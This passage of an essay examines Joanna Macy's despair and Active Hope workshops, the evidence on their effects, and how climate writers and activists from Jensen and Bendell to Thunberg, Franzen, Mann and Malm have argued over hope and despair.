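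More than a year later, Macy chaired a week-long seminar on planetary survival at the University of Notre Dame. The participants, about half of them scientists, had come with academic papers. She asked them to introduce themselves by describing how the global crisis had affected them in the past year. Soon they were meeting morning, noon and night, and laughing a good deal. Late one evening they named what had happened "despair work", after the grief work that bereaved people do. The comparison is imperfect, because mourners have to accept a loss, which the participants did not intend to do.

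Macy wrote an article about the seminar and left for a year's work in South Asia. While she was away, readers passed around photocopies of photocopies, "like some samizdat", and when she came back they wanted her to teach them how to do it. According to the Work That Reconnects Network's *From Despair to Empowerment*, she developed the workshops with the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey, when talk of nuclear first strikes terrified anyone who could bear to think about it. Her handbook for facilitators, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*, came out in 1983 with about 47 exercises.

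By then Macy had come to prefer the phrase "pain for the world" to "despair". Despair means a loss of hope, but the anger, fear and sorrow that people voiced in the workshops could exist alongside hope.

### Why buried grief might paralyse people

Macy thought that many people who seem apathetic about nuclear war or dying forests are too distressed to look. They hide the distress, often to protect the people they love, so each imagines being the only one who feels it. To keep the feeling down, they avoid whatever might set it off, and a growing number of people told Macy they had stopped reading newspapers. In an essay for the 1995 anthology *Ecopsychology*, Macy added that repression "drains the body, dulls the mind", and that bringing the buried feeling to the surface releases energy. If she is right, campaigners who respond to apathy with more frightening facts will probably make it worse.

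The claim about avoidance is plausible, but the one about stored energy is closer to a metaphor than a mechanism. Macy told Rowan that the work goes beyond catharsis because it changes how people see themselves. In *Gaian psychology in practice* (2019), her later co-author Johnstone cites 1986 research in which people who had opportunities to talk through traumatic events had better health. But better health doesn't imply more activism, and living through a trauma differs from expecting a catastrophe.

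### Likelihood and desire

The workshops continued after the Cold War. In 1985 Macy and the Australian activist John Seed devised a ritual for rainforest campaigners, and the workshops' focus gradually shifted from nuclear weapons to ecology. In 1998 the workshops took their present name, the Work That Reconnects, which Macy's husband, Fran, had suggested. Chris Johnstone, a British doctor who specialised in behaviour change and addiction recovery, had met Macy at a week-long training in Scotland in 1989. In 2012 they published *Active Hope*, which adapts the workshops for individual readers and book groups.

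In *Defining Active Hope in a Changing World*, an excerpt from the introduction, Macy and Johnstone (2012) describe a woman called Jane who cared deeply about the world and was horrified by what was happening to it. She thought its complete wrecking was inevitable whatever she did, so she couldn't see why she should bother.

*Active Hope* distinguishes two meanings of "hope": hopefulness, the belief that the outcome one prefers is reasonably likely, and desire for that outcome. People who need hopefulness before they commit themselves will avoid any problem where they rate the chances low, which includes most of the problems in the book. Desire doesn't require good odds. When someone asked Jane what she would like to happen, she described without hesitation a world she longed for so much it hurt.

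Jane doesn't fit the theory of buried grief well, since she isn't burying anything. She is stuck because she thinks the odds are hopeless and assumes that one acts only when the odds are decent, and crying in a group would not obviously change either belief. *Active Hope* therefore offers workshop exercises for people who can't bear to look at the problem, and the three steps for people who have looked and concluded that there is no point in acting.

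Macy and Johnstone call active hope a practice, something one does rather than has, "like tai chi or gardening". In the 2012 edition, the three steps are to take a clear view of reality; to identify what one hopes for, as a direction for things to move in or as values one would like to see expressed; and to take steps in that direction. The 2022 revised edition, as quoted in *The hope wheel* (Finnegan and d'Abreu, 2024), expands the first step to include "acknowledging what we see and how we feel". This brings the workshops' concern with grief into the method. Because the step now puts facts and feelings together, a careless reader might treat dread as further evidence that things are bad. The subtitle also changed, from an offer to help readers face the mess "without going crazy" to a more ambitious promise of "unexpected resilience and creative power".

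On the standard account in philosophy, desire without any belief in possibility is only a wish. Macy and Johnstone say that active hope works even where people feel hopeless, but someone can feel hopeless and still believe there is a 1% chance of success, so this leaves open whether it could work at zero. Macy's friend and student Jess Serrante told Tricycle that Macy would give herself to the smallest glimmer of possibility that she could change something, which suggests that she wanted at least a glimmer. The steps are worded broadly enough to apply even when the main goal is impossible. A nurse in a town that is certain to fall can't hope to save it, but she can still hope to see kindness expressed there and act on that hope.

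### Taking Jane through the steps

Suppose Jane lives in a small town on a river and has ten free hours a month.

She begins with the clear view of reality, using her full forecast. She reads what she can and writes down numbers rather than the word "inevitable": a 97% chance that the world warms by more than 2°C, and a 90% chance that the river floods the lower streets within ten years. She must not adjust either figure to make herself feel better. Following the 2022 wording, she also writes that she is frightened, preferably on a separate line, because her fear is not evidence about the river.

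Next she sets the forecast aside and asks what she wants. She lists a stable climate, a river people can swim in, and no old person drowning because no neighbour knocked on the door. By her own figures she will almost certainly not get the stable climate, but she leaves it on the list because the list records what she cares about.

Then she has to act. She could write to legislators about emissions or organise a telephone chain to warn people of floods. Macy and Johnstone advise her against weighing her chances and proceeding only when she feels hopeful, so she doesn't let poor odds rule out either option. But she still needs her forecast to choose between them. The telephone chain is worth organising because she thinks a flood is likely; if she put the chance at 1%, her evenings would be better spent on something else. The letters may have one chance in a million of changing national policy,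 but that policy would affect many millions of people, so they aren't obviously a waste of time. She decides to spend eight hours on the chain and two on letters.

So Jane sets her forecast aside when she decides what to want and whether to act, but uses it to decide how to act. Macy and Johnstone don't put it this way. They write that "we focus on our intention and let it be our guide", and someone who took that literally would have no reason to choose the telephone chain over lighting a candle. The advice makes sense only if they object to requiring good odds before acting, and not to thinking about odds.

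If all goes well, Jane will be busier afterwards but just as pessimistic about the climate. She will have slipped into wishful thinking if six months of friendly meetings persuade her that the climate will be fine.

### The workshop spiral

A workshop can last from an hour or two to a weekend, and some trainings run for thirty days. Each workshop moves through four stages, which Macy called a spiral because people repeat them and find each round different.

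It starts with gratitude. Macy and Johnstone write in *Active Hope* that giving thanks builds the trust and buoyancy people need before they look at anything painful. In the shortest version, which takes a few minutes after a bad news report, a person pays attention to her breath and gives thanks for oxygen and her lungs. Gratitude tends to bring grief. Serrante gives the example of loving the water she swims in and then remembering the chemicals people dump in it.

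The next stage is honouring our pain for the world. Facilitators often begin gently by asking people in pairs or small groups to finish sentences such as "When I consider the condition of our world, I think things are getting…" Other exercises are more ceremonial. Nic, a climate activist interviewed for *Alchemizing Sorrow Into Deep Determination* (Hamilton, 2022), took part in one at a festival. The facilitators had placed bowls of water in the middle of the group, and for about half an hour anyone could go into the centre and say what they were grieving for while the rest watched and listened. Nic began to talk about the loss of species and broke down in tears, then cried again while describing it to Hamilton. Nic said they had turned their sorrow into "passion and deep determination" during the ritual, and now felt safe with grief because they knew the way out of it.

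In the stage of seeing with new eyes, participants consider what their pain implies. Macy took it as proof that people belong to a larger living whole, much as a cell belongs to a body. To make the idea vivid, facilitators may have participants speak as ancestors or as people not yet born, or act out how people centuries from now might find the remains of a nuclear power station. Macy and Johnstone also remind readers that they belong to a stream of life that has survived five mass extinctions, although most species alive at the time died out. The inference from pain to belonging is also weak, since a person can grieve for a stranger's child without being part of the same organism. A participant who doubts the metaphysics could still be glad to learn that others in the workshop share her feelings.

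The last stage is going forth. Each participant works out what she might do and picks a next step, and then, ideally, takes it.

### The three stories and the charge of prediction

Macy and Johnstone describe three stories through which people understand the present. In Business as Usual, little needs to change and the plot is about getting ahead. The Great Unravelling is the collapse of ecosystems, climate and societies that Business as Usual leads to. The Great Turning is a transition from an industrial society committed to growth to one that sustains life. They write that all three are happening, so readers should ask which one to put their energy behind instead of arguing about which is "right".

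They tell readers to manage without optimism, but they appear to have brought it back under another name. They compare the Great Turning to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which historians could name because they had already happened. They also ask readers to think of it as an adventure story in which the heroes start out underpowered, and they advise that when all feels lost, "that too can be part of the story". In most adventure stories the heroes win. A reader who takes this to heart can treat any defeat as the middle of the plot, and then no amount of bad news will count against a happy ending. Some admirers do seem to have expected the Great Turning to arrive. The British philosopher Rupert Read writes in *Remembering Joanna Macy* that it "may be slower than we hoped".

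Macy answered that she was describing something people are doing now, and that it might fail. In WellBeing's *Activist Joanna Macy's acts of hope*, she says that "even if we don't make it" and the unravelling goes too fast, people can be grateful that they gave it their best shot. She also said that the campaigners who moved her most knew "it could be curtains" and kept working anyway. Serrante, too, says that nobody can know how it will turn out.

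This shows that Macy wasn't predicting success, but it doesn't justify the advice not to argue about which story is right. A town may open a cooperative farm in the same week that a company opens a coal mine, but anyone who wants a clear view of reality has to ask which is bigger and which is growing faster. Someone who chooses a story before asking this has skipped the first step of Active Hope. The adventure metaphor is harder to defend than the theory, because it appeals to people by suggesting an ending that Macy never promised.

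Tricycle's *Buddhism and Ecology* also attributes to Macy the argument that people should focus on what they would like to happen because they can't be sure how the future will turn out. This is close to Solnit's reasoning, but the case in *Active Hope* doesn't depend on it, because Jane could be right about the odds and still have reason to organise the telephone chain.

### Evaluations of the workshops

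Johnstone's study of his own workshops has the clearest numbers. He sent a questionnaire to all 40 people who had attended his residential workshops between December 1992 and November 1993, a year after each event, and 31 replied. More than 90% of them said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference to the state of the world. More than 80% said it had changed their lives, and over a quarter chose the top rating, "very deeply". He also asked about harm, and six people reported at least a little. One woman rated the workshop both very deeply harmful and very deeply healing. It had stirred up an old personal grief, and she left early and later went into therapy.

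Johnstone had no comparison group and took no measurements beforehand. The answers ranged from "not at all" to "very deeply", so participants couldn't report feeling less able to make a difference after the workshop. If the nine people who didn't reply had gained nothing, the 90% would fall to around 70%. He asked how people felt about their power to change things, but not what they went on to do. He acknowledges that he ran the study more out of curiosity than academic rigour.

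Hamilton's study is more detailed. She interviewed 13 people who had taken part in the Work That Reconnects or an Active Hope group, and four employees of a media organisation who had attended a day's training on their carbon footprints. Most of the interviews lasted between an hour and a half and three hours. One of the 13, Evie, who worked in financial services, had become vegetarian, "probably as a direct result of all of this", and thought twice about flying. Hamilton also found that people who did not keep up a practice tended to waver between facing the problem and shutting it out. This fits Macy's insistence on repeating the spiral, but it also means a single weekend may have little effect. The four employees can't serve as a control group, because their employer had arranged the training, while the other 13 had sought out a workshop and most already meditated or did something similar.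 Facilitators had passed on Hamilton's invitations, so people who disliked the experience may never have come forward.

The remaining studies are of the same kind or weaker. Lawrance (1986), in *The transformation of despair to empowerment*, interviewed five people who had already moved from despair to empowerment in the face of the nuclear threat, and so could not show how many others tried and failed. Hathaway (2017), in *Activating Hope in the Midst of Crisis*, reports a case study with young adults. Hamilton points out that much of this research comes from people who also run the workshops. Practitioners recommend the workshops anyway. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* lists Macy's groups among the models that practitioners value most, based on two papers. The courses that grew out of the book rely on testimonials. The University of East Anglia, for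 instance, quotes a participant who says that a six-week Active Hope programme "revitalised" their sense of agency.

None of these studies compares participants with similar people who did not attend. They give decent evidence that many participants value the workshops, but hardly any that the workshops make people more active than an evening socializing with fellow campaigners would. A facilitator with a waiting list could test this fairly cheaply by allocating places by lottery and asking all the applicants, six months later, how many hours they had given to a cause.

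### Macy's legacy

Macy died in Berkeley on 19 July 2025, aged 96. Tricycle credited her with integrating Buddhist teaching and systems theory. Solnit, who had met her only a few times, wrote that she had been important to tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Read (2025), in *Joanna Macy*, called her his teacher and an "unparalleled" eco-philosopher. Obituaries by admirers are better evidence of how much people loved her than of what she changed. The number of people who have taken part is also uncertain. Macy and Johnstone put it at hundreds of thousands, and WellBeing at tens of thousands. Participants are hard to count because Macy's network lets anyone use the exercises for free if they credit the source. Groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Transition Towns movement have used the exercises.

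Macy's successors at the Work That Reconnects Network have also criticised her work, saying that its framework and practices contained the biases and blind spots of the dominant culture. Since the 2010s, facilitators of colour have led a revision of many exercises. All 17 of Hamilton's interviewees were white, so the problem may have gone beyond wording.

Serrante recorded a podcast series with Macy near the end of Macy's life and found the episode on hope the hardest to make. She wrote three scripts for it before she realised that Macy wasn't much interested in the word. Whenever Serrante brought up hope, Macy wanted to talk about courage. Serrante says that even Macy sometimes asked whether there was really any point.

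## How climate activists adopted, disputed and rejected hope, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 the American environmental writer Derrick Jensen published the essay "Beyond Hope" in Orion magazine, and the blog How to Save the World reprinted it. He complained that editors kept asking him to write about the apocalypse but leave readers with a sense of hope. He refused, arguing that environmentalists were losing badly on every front and that hope was contributing to their defeat.

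Jensen had once asked the audience at a talk to define hope, and together they settled on "a longing for a future condition over which you have no agency". A passenger hopes her plane won't crash, since she isn't flying it, but people with food in the house don't hope to eat tomorrow, because they can simply eat. So people who say they hope the destruction of nature will stop have, in Jensen's view, given up their own ability to stop it. Jensen says his mother stayed with his abusive father partly because there were no women's shelters in the 1950s and 1960s, and partly because she falsely hoped his father would change. Rather than say he hopes coho salmon survive, Jensen says he will do whatever it takes to keep them from extinction.

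Jensen's two examples are extreme cases: the passenger has no control over her flight, and the man with a full fridge largely controls whether he eats. Most campaigning falls in between. Someone who gets a dam removed might raise the salmon's chance of survival from 20% to 25%, but she can't "make sure" they survive, which is what Jensen promises to do. English speakers ordinarily use "hope" in such situations, as when a student who has revised for weeks hopes to pass. Jensen has a good argument against waiting for rescue, but he turns it into an argument against hope by defining the word to exclude everyone who works for what they hope for.

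Jensen's view is closer to Havel's than it sounds. He says that results matter to an activist, but "they don't determine whether or not you make the effort", because people defend what they love. Havel called almost the same attitude hope. The book version, *From chapter "Hope"*, ends by allowing that hope may suit prisoners, while "free men and women don't need it". Havel had been a prisoner himself, and he continued to recommend hope after he became president.

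Their politics differ much more than their psychology. In the book version, Jensen also says he will do what it takes to bring civilisation down sooner rather than later, and his admirer at How to Save the World notes that he has no qualms about violence when other methods fail. So deciding to act from love and ignore the odds can lead to a salmon survey or to sabotage. A person who disregards her chance of success still has to consider how her actions may harm others, and a commitment to do "whatever it takes" discourages her from doing so.

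Jensen wrote that "when hope dies, action begins." In replies printed between Jensen's paragraphs, the blogger said he had lost much of his hope for civilisation over five years of reading Jensen, yet he called himself "the personification of inaction". He feared that he would be overwhelmed by the work if he joined the protests against a cormorant cull. He also wrote that most people have to turn away in order to go on living. His experience doesn't fit Jensen's claim, though one blogger can't refute a theory about activists in general.

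Another nature writer, David Gessner, thought Jensen was asking people to be something other than human. In *Mr. Hopeless*, Gessner wrote that environmentalists who strip people of hope give them "no chance at all". In *To Live or Not to Live*, a later column for Orion, Jensen asked himself whether he was optimistic, answered "Not in the slightest", and swore that he wouldn't quit. On the standard account of hope, he plainly has it, since he wants the salmon to live and thinks they might. He and Gessner disagree about whether other people work harder or give up when they stop expecting to win.

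Nelson and Vucetich, in *Abandon Hope*, gave a more careful argument that hope can weaken people's motives. Suppose someone recycles and stops flying only because she hopes this will help to avert disaster. All the other messages she gets suggest that disaster is guaranteed, and she has little reason to think that her example will move others. Each piece of bad news weakens her motive. According to Utne's *Give Up Hope for the Environment*, Nelson and Vucetich would rather she lived sustainably because it is right. This is a good reason not to rely only on hope of success, though a person can have both motives and keep one after losing the other.

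The word "hope" caused similar confusion about Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who called himself a "recovering environmentalist" in Orion. Grist's *I withdraw* presented him as a climate defeatist. Five years later, in Sierra Club's *Paul Kingsnorth Ditches False Hope for "Dark Ecology"* (2017), he said he had given up only false hope, and he was planting trees.

### Jem Bendell and the forecast of collapse

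Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, disagreed with most environmentalists about the facts. After a couple of months reading climate science, which he had not reviewed since 1994, he concluded that societies faced "inevitable near-term" collapse. Reviewers at a management journal asked for major changes, including that he not dishearten readers with this opinion. He declined, and the university released the paper, *Deep Adaptation*, in July 2018. People downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year, according to its revised edition (Bendell 2018).

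Bendell defines collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. He starts with signs that the climate is changing faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, had predicted. He cites research projecting 1.5°C of warming by around 2030 and 2°C by 2045. He also argues that some changes have become non-linear and no longer track human emissions. In an exchange reprinted by Resilience, Bendell concluded that "future warming is not under our control".

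The first step has held up fairly well, but most climate scientists disagree with Bendell on the second. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and that it should roughly stop once net emissions reach zero. Predicting when a food system or a government will fail would also take an argument about economics and politics, not just a date for 2°C. In the 2020 abstract, Bendell acknowledges that he hasn't made that argument and that the paper "does not prove the inevitability" of collapse, though he still believes collapse is inevitable.

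Jeremy Lent, a writer who shared much of Bendell's alarm, pressed him on whether collapse is likely or inevitable in a public exchange that began in April 2019. The answer affects what campaigners should do. If collapse is, say, 90% likely, there is still a one-in-ten chance of avoiding it, which campaigners might be able to increase. If it is inevitable, all the effort should go into preparing. Bendell's evidence can't support the word "inevitable", and his followers now use a looser formula, in which collapse is "likely, inevitable or already unfolding".

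His advice is less dramatic than the forecast. *The Four "R's"*, a guide from the Deep Adaptation movement, which grew out of the paper, lists four questions: what people most want to keep, what they must let go of to avoid making matters worse, what they could bring back to help them, and who they should make peace with. Someone who thinks collapse is only moderately likely could use all four.

People kept telling Bendell that the public needs hope. *People need hope, Jem* (Bendell, 2019) explains that he knew the case for it from working on political communications in the 2017 British election and teaching senior executives to inspire their staff. He answered that despair can do people good. An excerpt from *Deep Adaptation* compares despair with bereavement or a terminal diagnosis, after which some people report that they have grown. The comparison with a terminal diagnosis holds only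 if the diagnosis is correct. A dying patient may be right to stop treatment and see her children, but the same decision would be disastrous for a patient who had misread her scan and had a curable disease.

### Greta Thunberg and Extinction Rebellion

A few weeks after Bendell's paper appeared, fifteen-year-old Greta Thunberg sat down outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Near the end of a talk in Stockholm that autumn, she said that speakers usually turn at this point to hope, solar panels and the circular economy, but that she would not. She said thirty years of "pep talking" had not worked, because emissions had not fallen. People do need hope, she added, but they need action more: "Once we start to act, hope is everywhere." The talk appears in *Greta Thunberg speeches*, a collection on her movement's website.

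Thunberg's evidence against pep talks is thin. Emissions might have risen faster without the talks, and emissions also kept rising after the school strikes, which doesn't show that the strikes failed. Her view of when hope arises is more interesting. Jensen thinks people must lose hope before they act, and Gessner thinks they need hope before they act. Thunberg thinks hope comes after action, so people don't have to wait until they feel hopeful to act.

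At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, Greta Thunberg told business leaders, "I don't want your hope." She wanted them to panic and then to act as if their house were on fire. She was objecting to adults who offered young people hope in place of emission cuts. In the same speech, Thunberg (2019), *Address at World Economic Forum*, she says there is "still time to turn everything around", although people often quote her as rejecting hope. In another speech there, she challenged companies to put the climate ahead of their economic goals. She told them she didn't believe for one second that they would, but she asked anyway and invited them to prove her wrong.

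In Paris that July, she also gave French legislators figures for the remaining carbon budget. She said that at the start of 2018 the world could emit 420 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. By the time she spoke, fewer than 360 billion tonnes were left, or about eight and a half years of emissions at the rate then. She mentioned a larger budget that would give a 50% chance and asked why anyone should accept those odds.

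By 2022 Thunberg had reclaimed the word "hope." In an excerpt from her anthology *The Climate Book* published by Daily Maverick (2022), she writes that hope is something people have to earn, and that "Hope is taking action." This is close to Macy's active hope and to Kaba's idea of hope as a discipline. Thunberg's advice had hardly changed since Stockholm, but she now called the action itself "hope."

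Extinction Rebellion (XR) began its campaign of civil disobedience in London on 31 October 2018. Thunberg spoke at the launch, and the activist Donnachadh McCarthy talked about his grief. The organisers had planned only a symbolic event, but when police gave the crowd half an hour to leave, McCarthy asked who would sit in the road with him. One person raised a hand, then the writer George Monbiot and some others sat down, and police arrested fifteen people. In The Nation's *There's Only One Antidote for Climate Despair*, Clare Farrell, one of XR's founders, quotes an early slogan to explain how she kept going, "Hope dies, action begins." XR's Hanover branch later used the slogan as the title of a book, *Hope dies – Action begins*.

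The slogan probably comes from Jensen, and Farrell understands hope as he does. In The Ideaspace's *Extinction Rebellion cofounder Clare Farrell on moving from hope to action*, she says that to her it means "I hope someone else will fix it". But XR wanted the government to change its mind, an aim Jensen had dismissed. It asked ministers to tell the truth about the crisis, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and set up a citizens' assembly to direct the work. Members blocked five London bridges in November 2018 and occupied parts of the city for days the following April, when police made more than 1,100 arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency within two weeks. The assembly that followed in 2020 had no binding powers, and Britain was still far from net zero at the end of 2025.

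### Diana Stuart's interviews with XR activists

In the summer of 2019, the American sociologist Diana Stuart went to Britain to study what motivated XR activists. She found active members through XR's Facebook pages, wrote to 72 of them and interviewed 25 in London, Stroud, Cardiff and Pembrokeshire, for between 40 minutes and two hours each. She also attended a local meeting and a training day, read XR's handbook and watched its recruitment talks. *Radical Hope* (Stuart, 2020) reports that 84% of the interviewees used the word "hope" when they talked about their motives or the future, although Stuart had prepared no questions about it.

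Many of them said they had no hope. Her seventh interviewee said, "We have failed miserably. It is already too late." The same person had tried petitions and the Green Party without success, and intended to stay with XR until the government acted, for the sake of a daughter. Another thought even a one-in-a-million chance was worth trying. A third described XR's attitude as "virtue ethics", meaning that members do what is right without being too attached to the outcome. One who was trying to do this admitted it was "a big ask". Several talked about preparing for a harder life, and one wanted children to learn to mend clothes, find food and live without electricity.

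Stuart concludes that the activists she interviewed no longer believed that technology would rescue everyone or waited for other people to act. They had also given up on a world without warming, which was already impossible. They had gained "radical hope", a hope for what is left, which she thinks grew out of despair. One interviewee, who had been depressed about the climate before joining XR, said, "I am in active hope again," using Macy's phrase.

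The interviews are good evidence that people can be very gloomy about the climate and still risk arrest, but weaker evidence that gloom leads to activism. Stuart interviewed only people who were active, so her sample left out anyone who had despaired and stayed at home. All 25 were white, and all had answered a message from a stranger. She suggests that radical hope may make XR more effective, but she didn't compare XR with a more or less hopeful group.

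Stuart's reasoning is also circular. She writes that if action requires hope, the activists must have some form of it. Jensen and Farrell deny that action requires hope, so her argument can't count against them. Still, what her interviewees said gives her conclusion some independent support. People who say "there will always be something left to save" want an outcome and think it possible, whatever they call their state of mind. The seventh interviewee had no hope that warming would stop but some hope that a government might act, and saw no contradiction.

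### Jonathan Franzen stops pretending

On 8 September 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that the world would not keep warming below 2°C and that people should admit it. To meet the target, he wrote, every major polluting country would have to rebuild its economy, spend vast sums without waste, and persuade millions of people who hate government to accept high taxes and a less comfortable life. He said he could imagine ten thousand scenarios and not see the target met in any of them.

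The reaction to Franzen's essay was furious. *Fight for Climate Action or "Stop Pretending"?*, from the American environmental group NRDC, called the essay defeatism and a "cousin to climate denialism". Current Affairs' *Franzen's Privileged Climate Resignation Is Deadly And Useless* (2019) summed up his advice as "just garden and be nice". KQED's *Jonathan Franzen Says It's Too Late for Us on Climate Change* reported that climate scientists objected to his account of the science. Franzen later told New Humanist that the hundreds of individual readers who responded to him had understood him well, and he distinguished them from the larger reaction on social media.

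Franzen (2019), in *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, supports cutting emissions, even by half measures, and says that one fewer devastating hurricane would be a goal worth pursuing. He wants money for disaster preparation as well as trains. He calls fair elections, a free press and humane immigration policy "climate actions", since a hotter world will need working institutions. His example is a small farm in Santa Cruz that gives homeless people jobs.

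Franzen uses two senses of hope without separating them. He recommends a "balanced portfolio of hopes", with some long shots and plenty of local battles that people could realistically win. Macy and Johnstone say activists can manage without this kind of hopefulness. But Franzen also writes that cutting emissions would be right "even if it had no effect at all", which is Havel's and XR's reason for acting.

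Franzen and the XR member would disagree about whether to go back to blocking a bridge on Monday. Franzen thinks a full-scale fight against warming made sense only while people could still win it. He argues that past roughly two degrees, feedbacks take over, and "in the long run, it probably makes no difference how badly we overshoot". If this were true, much of the case for large and costly emission cuts would disappear after 2°C, and people could fight only for a delay. Franzen also misunderstands climate projections. He thinks a scientist who predicts a two-degree rise means at least two degrees, but a best estimate can turn out too high as well as too low.

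His political forecast has held up better. The UN currently estimates that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, so he did not exaggerate how hard the target would be to meet. He had some reason to be pessimistic about governments, but he was wrong about what their failure would mean.

### Why every fraction of a degree counts

The journalist David Wallace-Wells, whom Stuart quotes in her reply to Franzen, writes that "global warming is not binary". The next decade can always bring more warming or less. The IPCC's 2021 assessment allows a rough calculation. Its best estimate is that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, so for emissions of *E* billion tonnes,

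extra warming ≈ 0.45°C × *E* / 1,000.

Thunberg told the French legislators that the world emits 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, each year adds about 0.02°C of warming. If campaigners close a coal plant that would have emitted five million tonnes a year for another twenty years, and nobody burns the coal elsewhere, they prevent slightly less than 0.00005°C. This small reduction applies to the whole planet for centuries, whether or not the world meets any target.

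Suppose someone gives the world a 3% chance of staying below 2°C. If only that target matters, almost everything she does will probably be wasted. But if harm rises with temperature, her work has value in the other 97% of cases too. The IPCC's 2018 special report projected that 70–90% of tropical coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C, and more than 99% at 2°C. Even after warming reached 1.5°C, preventing another half degree would therefore save most of the remaining reefs.

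Each additional tenth of a degree probably also does more harm than the last. If warming from 2.7°C to 2.8°C does more damage than warming from 1.5°C to 1.6°C, then preventing a tenth of a degree is worth more when the world is already hotter, contrary to the usual argument for giving up. The exception would be a threshold like Franzen's, beyond which nothing people do matters. Scientists worry about thresholds, in ice sheets and elsewhere, but there are many of them at different temperatures, so after crossing one there is still reason to avoid the next.

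Activists have not always found it easy to see climate change as a matter of degree. In *Sustainable Activism*, a study based on interviews with British direct-action campaigners, Randall (2016) identified "all or nothing" and "now or never" as ways of thinking that can lead to despair. Thunberg used similar language at Davos, where she said, "Either we prevent 1.5 degree of warming or we don't," and that there were no grey areas when it came to survival. Edwards, a contributor to Thunberg's anthology *The Climate Book*, takes a different view and calls climate change "a curve that we can keep bending", according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

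Thunberg had a reason to be strict, though. She told the French legislators that the real danger was companies and politicians who used distant dates and "clever accounting" to look as if they were acting. Oil companies can also boast about fractions of a degree, and a fixed limit makes it harder to pass off a small cut as enough. Someone whose island will be under water at 1.7°C gains little from a rise of 1.8°C instead of 2°C. Counting fractions of a degree shows a campaigner that her work still has value, but not how much a government owes.

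### Three arguments against surrender

Franzen and Bendell had made pessimism popular enough that other writers attacked it as a danger in its own right in three books published in 2020 and early 2021. These writers recommended quite different remedies.

Christiana Figueres ran the UN climate negotiations from 2010 to 2016. She took the job after the Copenhagen summit failed, and soon afterwards a reporter asked her whether a global agreement would ever be possible. "Not in my lifetime," she answered. She decided that nobody could deliver an agreement with that attitude, and set out to change it, beginning with herself. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. In *The Future We Choose* (2020), Figueres and her colleague Tom Rivett-Carnac call the attitude she wanted instead "stubborn optimism". They treat optimism as something people bring to a task rather than a reward for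 finishing it.

Figueres had no new evidence about the talks when she changed her mind, so her optimism would be wishful thinking if it were a forecast. It is easier to defend as a stance, and in a negotiation it may even affect the odds. A government that expects the others to walk out will offer little, while one that expects a deal has a reason to make concessions, so a chairwoman who looks confident can make success more likely. Confidence has no such effect on ice sheets or the rest of the physical climate. The Paris talks succeeded in producing an agreement, but governments have not kept to its 1.5°C goal, so it has been less successful at cutting emissions.

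Figueres and Thunberg wanted similar emissions cuts by nearly the same date. *The Future We Choose* calls for the world to halve its emissions by 2030, and at Davos Thunberg demanded a cut of at least 50% within twelve years. But Figueres thought people would do more if they felt they could succeed, while Thunberg thought fear would make them do more.

In *The New Climate War* (2021), the American climate scientist Michael Mann argues that fossil fuel interests, having lost the argument over whether warming is real, now benefit from anything that keeps people from acting, including "doomism", the belief that it is too late. He thinks doomism may now be a bigger threat than denial. Mann disputes Bendell on the facts, pointing out that surface warming should stop soon after net emissions reach zero, so the amount of future warming is largely up to people. He wants a price on carbon and support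 for renewable energy, and he wants activists to stress both urgency and agency.

Mann's corrections of the science are well supported, but his claim that gloom discourages action is harder to assess. Some people surely do stop acting when they hear "too late". But Farrell and Stuart's interviewees heard much the same thing and blocked bridges, and a scientist who treats every gloomy activist as an obstacle will end up fighting some of the most active people in the movement. Whether collapse is inevitable also doesn't depend on whether saying so discourages people or helps oil companies.

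Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar and activist, saw little value in Figueres's diplomacy. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), he argues that the climate movement should destroy fossil fuel equipment without hurting people. His last chapter attacks Franzen and another American writer, Roy Scranton, for fatalism. Malm argues that they wrongly infer from governments' failure so far that emissions cuts are impossible. In his view, governments have failed partly because people don't resist, so anyone who gives up because of that failure helps make their own forecast come true. He also insists that every additional pipeline matters, however many already exist.

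The argument that forecasts of defeat are self-fulfilling applies when many people give up together. It is weaker against one novelist, whose decision to stay home barely changes the odds of success. It also doesn't show that sabotage would improve those odds, since blowing up pipelines might do more harm by losing the movement support than good by reducing emissions.

Near the end, Malm goes further and argues that resistance would be worthwhile even if it were too late. He invokes the Jews who fought in the Warsaw ghetto with no prospect of winning. Jensen had used the same uprising in 2006 to show what people become when they give up hope. Malm is a fierce critic of despair and Jensen of hope, but both conclude from the uprising that people should fight anyway. The comparison flatters them both, because the fighters in Warsaw faced certain death and had no peaceful means left, while most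 climate activists in rich countries will probably be alive next year and can still vote, sue and organise.

### Pessimists who keep working

Andrew Boyd, an American activist, helped create the Climate Clock, a huge display in New York that counts down the time left before the world uses up its carbon budget for 1.5°C. In *I Want a Better Catastrophe* (2023), he accepts that some catastrophe is now unavoidable and asks how to live with that and go on organising. He discusses the question with activists and thinkers, including Joanna Macy, and uses a lot of humour. The title reflects the argument about fractions of a degree, that if a disaster can be more or less severe, people can work to make it less severe without pretending to expect a good outcome.

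The clock's countdown gives people a deadline, which moves them to protest, but those who take it seriously may well conclude at zero that it is too late to act. Boyd's book is the better guide to what to do after the deadline passes.

Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, defends a similar attitude on more general grounds. She argues in *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) that people confuse pessimism, which means not counting on things getting better, with fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will matter. She wants people to avoid fatalism and to strive for change without certainties, expecting nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they did what they ought to have done. This is Havel's hope without the "certainty". It fits Thunberg's approach at Davos, where she made requests of companies that she expected to refuse.

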